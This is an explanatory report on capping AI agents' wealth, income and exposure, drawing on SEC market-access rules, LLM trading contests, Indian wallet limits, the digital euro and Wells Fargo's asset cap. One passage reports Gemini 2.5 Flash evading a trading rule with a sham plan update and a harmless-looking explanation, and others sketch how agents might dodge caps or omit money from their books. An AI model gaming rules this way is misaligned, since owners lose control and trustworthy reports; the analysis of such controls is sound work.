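The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to prevent such accidents, and explained it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

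The rule requires a broker's controls to work automatically, before an order reaches the exchange. They must be reasonably designed to reject an order if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on credit or capital;
- its price or size looks wrong, or it appears to duplicate an earlier order;
- the customer isn't allowed to trade that security, or the order breaks a rule that applies before a trade.

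The price check catches mistakes that a spending limit would miss. In one of the SEC's examples, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 instead enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000, which also totals $4,000.

Some firms wanted to count only completed trades towards the credit limit, but the SEC required brokers to count orders as customers enter them, much as Circle counts a token approval before any tokens move. Because some traders cancel most of their orders, the SEC let brokers count unfilled orders in proportion to how likely they are to go through. If a customer has $100,000 of open orders and usually completes 5% of them, a broker might count $5,000. This estimate is probably least reliable when prices move sharply, because many more of the orders may go through at once.

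To apply the limits, a broker needs the customer's current positions, open orders and recent order history, as well as the latest market prices. If the customer trades only through that broker, the broker's own records contain everything except the prices. The rule also requires surveillance staff to receive a report of each trade immediately afterwards. The broker must generally control the checks itself, so a customer's promise that its own software has limits would not be enough.

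The rule doesn't limit profits, because it is meant to protect brokers and markets from customers who trade more than they can pay for, and a customer's profits don't create that danger. It lets each broker choose the size of the limits. Knight had most of the necessary information but hadn't used it to stop orders. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

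### Six models with $10,000 each

In October 2025 the AI lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains the rules of the contest, Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date whose value follows the price of a coin. A trader puts down a deposit and takes a position many times larger. If the price moves too far against the trader, the exchange liquidates the position, closing it to keep the loss from exceeding the deposit.

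Every two or three minutes, each model received market prices and the state of its account. It could bet on a rise or fall in any of six coins, hold a position or close it. Nof1 told the models to maximise profit and required them to set, for each position, a profit target and a stop-loss, which is a price at which to exit a losing trade. Nof1 describes no cap on an account's gains, and no limit on its total losses except the money in the account.

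The contest ended on 3 November. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each lost between 42% and 59% of their money. The six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

A single run of just over two weeks is weak evidence of which model trades best, and Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck. The contest is also a poor guide to how much risk the models would take on their own. In earlier trials the models made many small trades and lost their gains to fees, so Nof1 introduced borrowing and encouraged fewer, larger positions.

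A cap's effect depends on what it counts, as one account that Nof1 published in detail shows. On 20 October, Claude had open positions in bitcoin, ether and XRP, all bets that prices would rise.

| What a cap might count | Claude's account |
|---|---|
| Available cash | $4,305 |
| Account value without unrealised gains | $9,720 |
| Account value at market prices | $12,296 |
| Gross exposure | $91,219 |

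A $12,000 balance cap that counted only available cash would have swept nothing. If the owner's books had ignored gains on open positions, they would have shown Claude losing money, although it was up 23% at market prices. Its gross exposure was 7.4 times the value of the account, so a fall of about 13.5% in all three coins would have lost everything. The exchange would have liquidated the bitcoin position, by far the largest, after a 6.2% fall in bitcoin's price.

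Claude had opened the bitcoin position at $108,026 with 20 times leverage, so its deposit was a twentieth of the contract's value. An outlay cap could count either the deposit of about $3,350 or the full value of about $67,000. When bitcoin reached Claude's target of $111,000, the exchange closed the position automatically. The price had risen by less than 3%, but the profit before fees was about $1,840, or 55% of the deposit. Claude had lost all its gains by the end of the contest, when ForkLog put its balance at $5,799.

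Nof1 also saw a model get around a cap in a trial before the contest. The trial's rules forbade more than three consecutive decisions to hold. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its private reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time, so it issued a command to update its trading plan and gave an innocuous explanation. It then went back to holding, so the cap didn't change how it traded.

### Limits in a larger trading test

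The trading lab DX Research Group ran a much larger test with real money (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*). For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with ether that their owners had deposited in separate accounts, called vaults. Owners could adjust an agent's strategy but couldn't choose its trades. The agents could spend only what was in their vaults, so they couldn't build up positions like Claude's.

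The agents could swap tokens but could not withdraw money or change their own limits. Software outside the model rejected any trade that was larger than the owner's maximum, was at too bad a price or involved a token that wasn't on the approved list. An agent could still lose everything in the vault on bad trades.

An owner could set the maximum trade size anywhere from 5% to 100%. If the percentage applies to the ether left in the vault, an agent limited to 5% can still spend more than half the ether in 14 purchases. The system called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour, so this would take about an hour. A percentage limit also rises in dollar terms as the agent gets richer.

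*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit and that the median vault returned about half of its deposit. It also covers a later group of agents that traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. These agents typically used fivefold leverage in both calm and volatile markets. The exchange, or the program simulating it, liquidated only 205 of the 6,400 positions examined, but these accounted for 74% of the gross losses.

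Asking an agent to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation didn't make it more careful. Agents that stated the figure had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't. Barton and colleagues think stating the figure was a sign that an agent already intended to trade aggressively, so the calculation may not have caused the difference.

Closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain looked more promising. Barton and colleagues estimate that this would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by preventing the worst losses, but the agents would still have lost money overall. Limiting the gain from each trade doesn't cap an agent's wealth, since 18 gains of 4% in a row would double its money.

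Such a limit also has to be in place from the start of the trade. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without a protective order. Barton and colleagues recommend opening the position and placing the protective order in a single step, so that an agent can't do one without the other.

### Positions, debts and prices in time

A bank would struggle to cap a trading agent's wealth. It would see $10,000 go to an exchange, but not what the account gained or lost before the agent withdrew money. The exchange can track the agent's wealth much better because it records the agent's positions and debts alongside current prices. It already uses this information to liquidate positions that lose too much. In principle, it could also close positions and send the proceeds to the owner once an account's value rose above a ceiling, but neither Nof1 nor DX Research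 Group describes such a control.

The faster an agent can trade, the more often the exchange needs to check it. The system for the second group of DX agents recorded each account's value about every two and a half minutes. That would be reasonably frequent for the models in Alpha Arena, which made decisions at about the same pace. Knight added an average of about $370 million to its gross exposure every two and a half minutes. For a program that fast, each new order has to count against an exposure cap before the program can send the next.

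Prices can also become outdated between checks even if the agent does nothing. In the largest wave of selling among the DX vaults, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median of 9.5 seconds between sales. At that pace, about 16 sales would occur between two valuations. An agent holding POOPCOIN might appear to be over its ceiling because its tokens were valued at a price it could no longer get.

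If an agent trades on several exchanges, none of them can see its total wealth. The SEC faced a similar problem with credit limits, and allowed brokers to split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, provided they didn't move unused credit from one exchange to another. An owner could split a ceiling on wealth in the same way, as long as the owner knew about all of the agent's accounts. No exchange would then need to see the others' records, but an agent that reached $200,000 on one exchange couldn't keep any further gains there, even if it had lost everything on the other four.

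## Payment accounts for people: India's prepaid wallets and the digital euro

None of the agent accounts described so far limits how much money comes in, but payment companies have for years limited how much their human customers can receive. In India, a person can open a prepaid wallet with little more than a phone number, but the company that runs it must cap how much money can be added, how much the wallet can hold and, for one type, how much can be taken out. The euro area plans to cap how many digital euros each person may hold, however many providers they use.

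### Three caps on one wallet

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), sets the wallet limits in its *Master Directions on Prepaid Payment Instruments (PPIs)* (2021), last updated in December 2024. To open a "small" wallet, a customer confirms a mobile number with a one-time code and declares a name and an identity document number. A "full-KYC" ("know your customer") wallet requires a full identity check. In the table, ₹10,000 is worth about $106 at the mid-November 2026 exchange rate.

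| Limit | Small wallet that accepts cash | Small wallet that doesn't | Full-KYC wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded per month | ₹10,000 | ₹10,000 | ₹50,000 in cash, otherwise none |
| Loaded per financial year | ₹120,000 | ₹120,000 | None |
| Held at any time | ₹10,000 | ₹10,000 | ₹200,000 |
| Spent per month | ₹10,000 | None | None on purchases |

The loading limits are inflow caps, the holding limit is a balance cap and the spending limit is a gross outlay cap. A small wallet that accepts cash has all three.

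If the issuer counts calendar months, the yearly loading limit adds nothing, since twelve months at ₹10,000 come to exactly ₹120,000. With only the monthly limit, someone who loaded ₹10,000 every month and spent nothing would have ₹120,000 after a year. The holding limit prevents this, but on its own it would let someone who emptied and refilled the wallet every day spend ₹300,000 in a month.

The monthly spending limit adds the least. It matters when a holder has money left from an earlier month. Without it, someone who starts the month with ₹10,000 could spend that, load another ₹10,000 and spend that too, as the small wallet that doesn't accept cash allows. Over a year, the limit only lowers the most a holder could spend from ₹130,000 to ₹120,000. RBI probably applies it only to the small wallet that accepts cash because cash is harder to trace than money from a bank account or card.

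Suppose a holder starts June with ₹6,000 in a small wallet that accepts cash, and has neither loaded nor spent anything yet that month.

| Date | What the holder tries to do | Limit that applies | Most the issuer may allow | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Load ₹5,000 | Holding | ₹4,000 | ₹10,000 |
| 5 June | Spend ₹7,000 | None | ₹7,000 | ₹3,000 |
| 10 June | Load ₹7,000 | Monthly loading | ₹6,000 | ₹9,000 |
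| 20 June | Spend ₹4,000 | Monthly spending | ₹3,000 | ₹6,000 |

The holder ends June with the same ₹6,000. On 1 July the monthly totals return to zero, but the holder can load only ₹4,000 before spending something.

### Payments over the limit

RBI tells issuers to adhere strictly to the limits but mostly lets them decide how to enforce them. An issuer can refuse a load because the wallet balance exists only as an entry in its own records. A non-bank issuer may return money that a customer loaded by mistake, but only to the source it came from.

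When a family member abroad sends money through a personal remittance scheme, RBI lets the issuer put at most ₹50,000 of each transfer into the recipient's full-KYC wallet and requires it to pay the rest into the recipient's bank account.

These limits work only if the issuer's software applies them. In November 2026, RBI fined the payments company MobiKwik ₹900,000, partly for letting some customers exceed the limit on transfers to people they hadn't registered as recipients (Business Standard, *RBI fines MobiKwik ₹9 lakh over PPI transfer and fraud reporting lapses*, 2026). RBI found the excess transfers in an inspection, after they had gone through.

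Refunds may take a wallet over its limits. Suppose a holder buys an ₹8,000 phone in June, refills the wallet to ₹10,000 in July and then returns the phone. The issuer must credit the refund immediately, even though this brings the balance to ₹18,000. The refund to the wallet can't exceed the amount originally paid from it. If the holder bought the phone with a bank card, the refund can't go to the wallet.

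This exception is fair to customers, but a wallet holder and a friendly shopkeeper could abuse it. The holder could pay the shop ₹10,000 a month for six months, then have it cancel all six sales at once, leaving at least ₹60,000 in the wallet. Until then, the issuer would not see that money in the wallet, although it would still effectively belong to the holder. RBI requires issuers to watch for wallets that receive frequent refunds and to keep proof of each refund.

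The holder of a small wallet that accepts cash must also complete the full identity check within 24 months. Otherwise the issuer must stop all further credits, though the holder can still spend what is left. A similar rule for an AI agent would stop its income, but not its spending, unless a human renewed the account. A small balance cap would prevent the agent from saving enough to carry on for a long time after the deadline.

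### After a full identity check

RBI lets a full-KYC wallet hold ₹200,000, twenty times as much as a small one, and sets no monthly limit on loading it from a bank account. The holder can also send money to other people, which small wallets don't allow. They can send up to ₹200,000 a month to each registered recipient and up to ₹10,000 a month to everyone else. The holding limit is the main remaining restriction on a holder who only buys things. A wallet that received and spent ₹100,000 every day would handle ₹3 million a month without ever holding more than half the limit.

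RBI therefore sets tight limits on everything for users who haven't been identified, and a looser limit, mainly on balances, for those who have. This makes sense if the main worry is anonymous money. A payment provider that knows who owns an AI agent knows whom to hold responsible, but not whether the agent itself will behave well.

The loose limits may soon tighten. RBI published a draft replacement on 22 April 2026 and invited comments until 22 May (Khaitan & Co, 2026). It still appeared to be a draft in late November. RBI's *Master Direction on Prepaid Payment Instruments (PPIs), 2026* (2026) would give full-KYC wallets a monthly spending limit of ₹200,000 in addition to their holding limit. It would also cut the limit on cash loading to ₹10,000 a month and cap transfers to other people at ₹25,000 a month in total.

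Small wallets would lose their monthly and yearly loading limits but keep the ₹10,000 limits on holding and monthly spending. This would change very little, because the remaining limits also restrict how much a wallet can receive. If a wallet starts empty, its holder can spend at most ₹120,000 in a year and have at most ₹10,000 left, so the wallet can receive at most ₹130,000, compared with ₹120,000 today. The holder would mainly gain the ability to load ₹10,000, spend it and load another ₹10,000 in the same month.

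The same arithmetic gives the owner of an AI agent a way to cap its income without adding up its sales. If an agent starts with $1,000, may spend $1,000 a month and may never hold more than $2,000, it can receive at most $13,000 in a year. The provider only has to track the balance and outgoing payments, but it must refuse any deposit that would take the balance over the cap. If it instead sweeps the excess to the owner without counting the sweep as spending, the agent can bring in any amount. Allowing refunds to exceed the balance cap also raises the total the agent can receive.

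### The digital euro's overflow

The digital euro would be electronic cash issued by the European Central Bank (ECB), which people would use through banks and other payment providers. The ECB wants to limit how many digital euros each person can hold because banks fund loans with customers' deposits, and a rush to move deposits into digital euros could leave banks short of funds. If 300 million people each moved €3,000, banks would lose €900 billion of deposits. The limit would not apply to money in ordinary bank accounts.

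The ECB has modelled holding limits for the digital euro from €500 to €3,000 per person, and public discussion usually assumes the higher figure. The European Commission's 2023 proposal lets the ECB set the limit, while EU governments want an overall ceiling that the ECB's limit must stay under. Pitz (2026), in *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro*, listed the holding limit among the questions that members of the European Parliament hadn't settled by April.

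A person could link their digital euro account to an ordinary bank account. If the holding limit were €3,000 and someone with €2,800 received €500, the provider would put €200 in the digital euro account and send the other €300 to the bank account. The ECB calls this a waterfall. A reverse waterfall would cover payments larger than the digital euro balance. If the same person then paid €3,500, the provider would take the missing €500 from the bank account, and the shop would receive the full price in one payment.

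Without a linked account, the provider would have to refuse the €500 until the holder made room. Refusal inconveniences both the sender and the recipient, because neither the sender nor the sender's bank can normally know how much more the recipient's account can hold. Redirecting the excess to a linked account avoids this problem and keeps the recipient's balance private.

The holding limit would not restrict income or spending for someone with a linked account. It would not restrict wealth either, because the redirected money still belongs to that person. That is fine for the ECB, which only wants to limit how much money leaves the banks. But the same arrangement would not limit an AI agent that could use both accounts. To limit the agent, the linked account would have to belong to its owner, as it does with Ampersend's sweep, and the owner would need to cap the money going back to the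 agent.

The rules for shops are a closer match for an agent that earns money. A café that took €2,000 a day in digital euros would reach a €3,000 holding limit on its second day. Under the ECB's design, merchants would have a holding limit of zero, and the provider would send each payment straight to the merchant's bank account. The café could therefore take any amount without holding a digital euro balance. It would use the reverse waterfall to refund customers.

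### One limit across several providers

India's limits apply to each issuer separately. RBI requires an issuer to keep a central database so that customers can't get around the limits by buying several of its wallets in different places. Under the 2026 draft, each issuer could give a person only one wallet of each general type. But a person could still hold ₹50,000 in small wallets at five issuers, or ₹1 million if all five were full-KYC wallets.

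The ECB needs a limit per person rather than per account, because a saver with ten accounts could otherwise take ten times as much money out of the banks. The Commission's proposal would let a person have accounts at several providers and choose how to divide the limit among them, for example €2,000 at one bank and €1,000 at another. Each bank could then enforce its share from its own records, much as the SEC lets brokers split a customer's credit limit across exchanges.

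Each bank would need to know how much of the limit the customer had already allotted, but not the balances at other banks. The proposal allows the ECB to set up a central access point where providers could look up the allotted amount. If the customer above tried to open a third account, the new provider would find that none of the €3,000 was left. The customer would first have to reduce the amount allotted to one of the other banks.

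For that to work, a person must have the same identifier at every provider. A phone number wouldn't do, because one person can have several. A passport number wouldn't either, because a dual citizen who showed an Irish passport to one bank and an Italian passport to another would look like two people and could hold €6,000. An identity system would have to link both passports to the same person.

A central list of everyone with a digital euro account is a privacy risk. The list would need only a coded identifier for each person and the share allotted to each provider, not names or payments. According to the European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026), the economic affairs committee included privacy safeguards and limits on individual holdings in the position it adopted on 23 June, by 43 votes to 14. The committee also wants the digital euro to work offline. Providers can't look anything up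 during an offline payment, so the phone or card would have to enforce its own limit.

The zero limit for merchants avoids much of this difficulty. If each company could hold €3,000, a person who owned ten companies could hold €30,000 through them. With a limit of zero, the companies can't hold anything no matter how many there are, so nobody has to find out who owns them.

The public has not yet used any of this. Bonini (2026), in *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'*, reported that Parliament's full chamber had cleared the way for talks with EU governments to begin on 13 July. The two sides were still negotiating the law in November. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) describes a pilot planned for the second half of 2027, in which 36 payment providers would serve staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks. The ECB might issue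 the first digital euros in 2029, but only if the law passes, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Says Digital Euro Issuance in 2029 Depends on EU Law* (2026).

### Could providers do this for agents?

To enforce a limit per owner, a provider must know which agents have the same owner. Visa can identify them within its own system, because each owner verifies up to 25 agents with a Visa card and those agents share a wallet. A $2,000 ceiling on the wallet would cover all of them, while a separate $2,000 ceiling for each of 25 agents would let the group hold $50,000. However, a person with cards from two banks might count as two owners unless Visa compared their identities.

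Other providers know less about who their users are. Circle allows five wallets per user and confirms changes to the wallets' limits by email. If it tells users apart only by email address, someone with three addresses could have fifteen wallets. An automaton creates its own wallet and registers in a public directory, but the directory identifies the agent, which is of little use for limiting the person behind it.

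There also appears to be no shared register that Visa could check to see how much the same person's agents hold at Circle or in a bank. The digital euro's access point is the obvious model, but a similar register would be harder to build for agents. Euro area governments can require every provider of digital euros to use the access point, whereas an agent can use dollars, stablecoins and other tokens from providers in many countries, as well as wallets that have no provider. A register that covered only some of these would still help owners who wanted to keep their own agents within a limit, but it would do little to stop owners who wanted to avoid one.

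Companies complicate this further because they will often own agents. RBI's draft lets companies as well as people hold wallets, so an owner could cheaply get another limit by registering another company. A provider could trace companies back to the people who control them, as banks already try to do. It could also copy the rule for merchants by barring agents from holding any money and drawing each approved payment from the owner's account.

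Banks and issuers of prepaid wallets can already refuse or redirect incoming money, which is the second thing a provider needs. Ordinary blockchain wallets can't, so a provider can enforce a cap on one only after the money arrives, as Ampersend does with its sweep.

A cap on earnings needs a rule about which receipts count. India's loading limit does not distinguish wages from savings. If a holder moves ₹6,000 from their bank account to a small wallet, only ₹4,000 of that month's allowance remains for money from anybody else. This works for limiting what goes through a wallet, but an agent's owner might reasonably want to add money without reducing how much the agent can earn.

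Suppose an agent receives $1,900 in a month, made up of $900 from customers, $500 from its owner, $300 back from a supplier and $200 from another of its own wallets. A $1,200 cap on all receipts would block $700 of this. A cap on earnings would count only the $900 from customers. To apply an earnings cap, a provider could exclude both transfers between accounts with the same verified owner and refunds that match an earlier payment, then count everything else. It would be safer to include gifts and loans in the count, because otherwise a customer could label a payment as a gift or loan to avoid the cap.

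The provider can check a refund as RBI prescribes, by finding the original payment in its own records, regardless of how the sender describes the refund. An agent could still get round the rule by keeping what it bought from a supplier and having the supplier "refund" the price in return for other work. But the refund can't exceed what the agent originally paid, so an agent that has bought $300 of goods from a company can disguise at most $300 of income from that company as refunds.

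The $200 from the agent's other wallet is harder to check if a different provider holds that wallet. Unless the receiving provider can tell that both wallets have the same owner, it would have to count the transfer as income, and the agent could use up part of its earnings allowance just by moving its own money.

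## Wells Fargo: a bank under a ceiling on its assets

Wells Fargo, one of the four largest US banks, spent more than seven years under a ceiling on the assets it used to earn money. By contrast, most people with a prepaid wallet earn their money elsewhere, so a limit on the wallet hardly affects their income. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of banking groups, imposed the ceiling on Wells Fargo in February 2018 and removed it in 2025. In 2024, its last full year under the ceiling, the bank earned $19.7 billion in profit.

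### The order and its conditions

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and more scandals followed. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) says this happened because the bank had pursued growth without properly managing its risks, so serious problems didn't reach the board of directors as they should have.

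The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total consolidated assets at their level on 31 December 2017, which was about $1.95 trillion according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018). A bank's assets are mainly loans, securities and cash. Consolidated assets include those of subsidiaries, so the bank couldn't make room by moving loans to a company it owned. It could continue every line of business as long as its total assets stayed within the cap.

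The ceiling had no end date. The bank had 60 days to submit plans for better oversight and risk management. The Federal Reserve would lift the ceiling once it had accepted the plans, the bank had put them into practice, and an outside reviewer had checked the results. Executives expected this to take about a year. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* reports that the bank and the Federal Reserve needed months just to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant, and that the bank hired thousands of people to oversee risks and controls.

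The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025) took effect on 30 May 2025. It mentions "numerous supervisory activities" but doesn't describe them. In a published letter, House Financial Services Committee Democrats called the two-page order vague and asked for the evidence behind it. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 action in March 2026, after a second outside review.

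### Measuring size by an average

The Federal Reserve didn't judge the bank's size on any single day. From the second quarter of 2018, the bank had to satisfy this condition at the end of each quarter:

> (average assets this quarter + average assets last quarter) ÷ 2 ≤ assets on 31 December 2017

Auto Finance News reported that Tim Sloan, then the chief executive, described the assets counted against the cap as a daily average, which allowed "some flexibility to manage temporary asset fluctuations". If the bank averaged $1.90 trillion in assets in one quarter, it could average $2.00 trillion in the next.

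If only the last day of the quarter counted, the bank could get under the cap by selling assets that afternoon and buying them back the next morning. With a daily average, a one-day cut of $91 billion lowers the figure for a 91-day quarter by only $1 billion. A daily average would also work against an agent that bought computing credit just before each check on its balance and sold it afterwards.

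However, a long averaging period allows very large peaks. Suppose an owner caps an agent's average assets at $2,000 over two quarters, or 182 days. If the agent holds $1,000 on 181 of those days, it can hold $183,000 on the remaining day without breaching the ceiling. Averaging over a week would reduce the permitted peak to $8,000. A bank of Wells Fargo's size can't grow a hundredfold overnight, but an agent might, so its owner would also need a limit that applies at every moment.

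### Total assets and net worth

The order capped the bank's total assets without subtracting its debts. A cap on its net position would have subtracted them, and so would have treated most of the bank's business differently.

| Event | Change in total assets | Change in net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A customer deposits $100 | +$100 | None |
| The bank lends out $100 of its cash | None | None |
| The bank makes a $10 profit and keeps it as cash | +$10 | +$10 |
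| The bank pays that $10 to its shareholders | −$10 | −$10 |
| The bank sells a $100 loan at face value and repays a $100 debt | −$100 | None |

A deposit is a loan from the customer to the bank. It brings in cash and creates an equal debt, so it counts toward a ceiling on assets but not toward one on net worth. Profit that the bank earns and then pays out leaves both totals unchanged.

At the end of 2024, Wells Fargo had about $1.9 trillion in assets and a net worth, which banks call stockholders' equity, of $179.1 billion. Regulators usually want banks to have more equity, because losses reduce it before they reach depositors, so a ceiling on Wells Fargo's equity would have been a strange choice.

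A firm's net worth can't exceed its assets, so a ceiling on assets also limits net worth, though in this case very loosely. If Wells Fargo had kept its profits and used them to repay its debts, its net worth could in principle have grown more than tenfold without breaching the order. A ceiling on net worth doesn't limit assets at all. Under a $2,000 net-position cap, an agent with $2,000 of its own could borrow $100,000 and control $102,000, which is why trading also needs a limit on exposure. A ceiling on assets would stop the agent from taking the loan.

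For an agent with no debts, a cap on assets is the same as a cap on net worth. But if a customer pays the agent $5,000 in advance, its assets rise by $5,000 while its net worth stays the same, because it owes the customer $5,000 of work. A cap on assets may therefore block an ordinary order. Capping net worth avoids this, but the owner then has to check that the agent really owes the work.

### Deposits the bank turned away

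Because deposits add to assets, staying under the ceiling meant refusing some customers' money. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* that the bank pushed out $15 billion that financial institutions had deposited with it in the first quarter of 2018, before the first test of the ceiling. By the end of that year, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*, its assets had fallen to $1.895 trillion, $56 billion below the ceiling.

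That room mattered in the spring of 2020, when companies hit by the pandemic drew on their credit lines and deposited the cash. Arizent's *Wells Fargo struggling to stay under asset cap amid pandemic, CEO says* quotes the new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, on the "tough choices" this forced. Executives met daily to keep the bank within its limit, and it turned away some deposits. International Business Times' *Wells Fargo Forced To Unload Numerous Assets During Spring To Stay Under* reports that it also sold about 10% more receivables (money owed to it) than usual.

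*What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends* (Muccigrosso, 2025) describes a study of the ceiling co-written by Siddharth Vij, a finance researcher at the University of Georgia. The study found that the ceiling cost Wells Fargo deposits equal to 2.2% of all bank deposits. The bank favoured households and gave up larger corporate deposits, many of which went to regional banks. This left the customers who most needed a very large bank with one fewer to choose from. If an owner caps one of several agents, customers may likewise move to another of that owner's agents.

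More than five years after the ceiling took effect, Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at that moment because of trends in deposits and loan demand, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. He expected it to become one again.

### An exemption without a profit

In April 2020 the US government started the Paycheck Protection Program, under which banks made government-guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses. Wells Fargo calculated that it could lend only $10 billion before reaching its ceiling. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) let the bank exclude these loans from the ceiling, along with loans under a second emergency programme that was about to start.

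In return, for any quarter in which the bank excluded Paycheck Protection loans, it had to pay the processing fees on them to the US Treasury or to an approved non-profit that supported small businesses. Payment was due within 45 days of the quarter's end. Terms for the second programme were to follow. The exemption helped little at first. When the Paycheck Protection programme's initial $349 billion ran out days later, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of loans, according to Levitt.

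The condition on fees is worth copying. Suppose an agent has a $2,000 ceiling on its assets, and its owner exempts materials for confirmed orders so that the agent can take on larger jobs. The agent then has a reason to describe everything it buys as materials for an order, but much less of one if the profit on every exempt job goes to the owner. The exempt items also have to be easy to identify. A government-guaranteed loan is easy to identify, but computer parts could be for an order or for the agent's own use.

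### Where the profits went

The order didn't limit the bank's profits or specify how it should use them. Wells Fargo earned $19.1 billion in 2023 and $19.7 billion in 2024, and raised its dividend from $1.30 to $1.50 a share. In 2024 it returned $25 billion to shareholders, including $20 billion in share buybacks (Quartr, *Wells Fargo (WFC) Q4 2024 earnings summary*, 2026). That was about $5 billion more than its profit for the year, so the payments reduced its net worth.

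Share buybacks gave each remaining share a larger part of the bank, even though the bank itself did not grow. Total profit rose by 3% in 2024, but profit per share rose by 11%, partly because Wells Fargo had 7% fewer shares. Banks without a ceiling also buy back shares, so it is hard to know how much of the $20 billion in buybacks the order caused. Keeping a whole year's profit would have used only about 1% of the ceiling, and the bank could have made room for it by taking fewer deposits.

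Unlike Wells Fargo, a debt-free agent can't make room for more profit by repaying debt. Once it reaches a $2,000 ceiling, any further profit has to leave or go into something the ceiling doesn't count. A sweep sends the money to the owner, as dividends and buybacks sent Wells Fargo's money to its shareholders. Company law determines who a bank's shareholders are, but an agent's owner has to specify where the money goes.

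### Growth in what the ceiling didn't count

A bank can earn fees without adding to its assets. If it manages $1 million of a customer's investments, it earns a fee, but the investments still belong to the customer. It can also charge a fee for arranging a loan and then sell the loan to an investor.

Wells Fargo increased its fee-based revenue by 15% in 2024. Average loans fell from $943.9 billion to $915.4 billion that year, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Wells Fargo sees leap in net income*. Total revenue hardly changed, because lower interest income offset the extra fees. The bank says it sought more fee revenue to depend less on interest rates. That would have made sense without a ceiling too, but the ceiling gave it another reason to prefer fees.

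An agent could make a similar change. With $2,000 of assets, it can't buy $50,000 of equipment to resell, but it could introduce buyers to sellers for a 10% commission and earn $5,000 on the same sales. Only the commission would count toward the ceiling, once the agent received it. To limit the agent's influence on a market, its owner would have to look at the sales it arranged as well as its assets.

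The ceiling also counted a dollar of cash the same as a dollar lent to a risky company. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* describes how the bank got rid of excess cash and expanded its reverse repo business, in which it lends cash against securities. Regulators also measure risk-weighted assets, which give riskier assets more weight. These rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of Wells Fargo's total assets during 2018, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. Because total assets shrank, the risk-weighted total still fell slightly, so this is evidence that the mix of assets changed, not that the bank became riskier overall. An agent at its ceiling could increase its risk much more by replacing $2,000 of stablecoins with $2,000 of a joke cryptocurrency.

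### What the ceiling cost

The bank first estimated that the ceiling would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. By August 2020 the total cost had reached about $4 billion, according to a Bloomberg estimate in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020), and by February 2025 Levitt put it at more than $36 billion. The 2020 estimate assumes that the bank would otherwise have grown as fast and as profitably as its competitors, which it might not have done, especially after the scandals. Neither total includes what the bank spent fixing its controls.

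Wells Fargo quickly regained some of the lost growth. *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs* reported that the bank had $2.15 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, about 10% more than the old ceiling. In the final quarter its assets grew faster than those of the other seven US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. A bank can expand this fast after years of paying out profits because it grows mostly with other people's money. An agent that cannot borrow would have to grow from whatever its ceiling had let it keep.

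The cost also gave the order its force, because shareholders wanted growth and managers could restore it only by repairing the bank's controls. In October 2024 another US bank regulator used the same method, capping the assets of TD Bank's American retail business at $434 billion after investigations into money laundering. A payment provider could similarly hold an agent that sends false invoices at its current size until the owner has fixed the problem. This would put pressure on the owner without closing a business that customers rely on, but it would work less well if the owner could open an account with another provider the same day.

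### Who checked the figures

The Federal Reserve could enforce the ceiling with a number that Wells Fargo already had to report. Large US banking groups file standard accounts every quarter, and the order specified which lines to compare. An independent accounting firm audits the bank's annual accounts, and government examiners work at the largest US banks all year. The bank's directors also had to send a written progress report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Each director had signed the order, which bound them as well as the bank.

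No accounting rule requires anyone to combine an AI agent's wallets into one set of accounts, and no auditor counts its stock. The agent also has no directors who could lose their jobs, as four did at Wells Fargo in 2018. The owner could do some of this work, for example by having the provider report balances directly and paying somebody to check the rest. But an audit of an agent with $2,000 could easily cost more than the agent owns.

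Even a heavily supervised bank had gaps in its records. Levitt describes a branch manager who looked into a customer's complaint about an out-of-date balance and found unopened deposit bags in a closet. The money inside was probably missing from the bank's reported assets until someone recorded it. The bank's omission was careless, but an agent that keeps its own books could leave money out deliberately.

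## Two opposed proposals: agents that own assets and agents that hold no money

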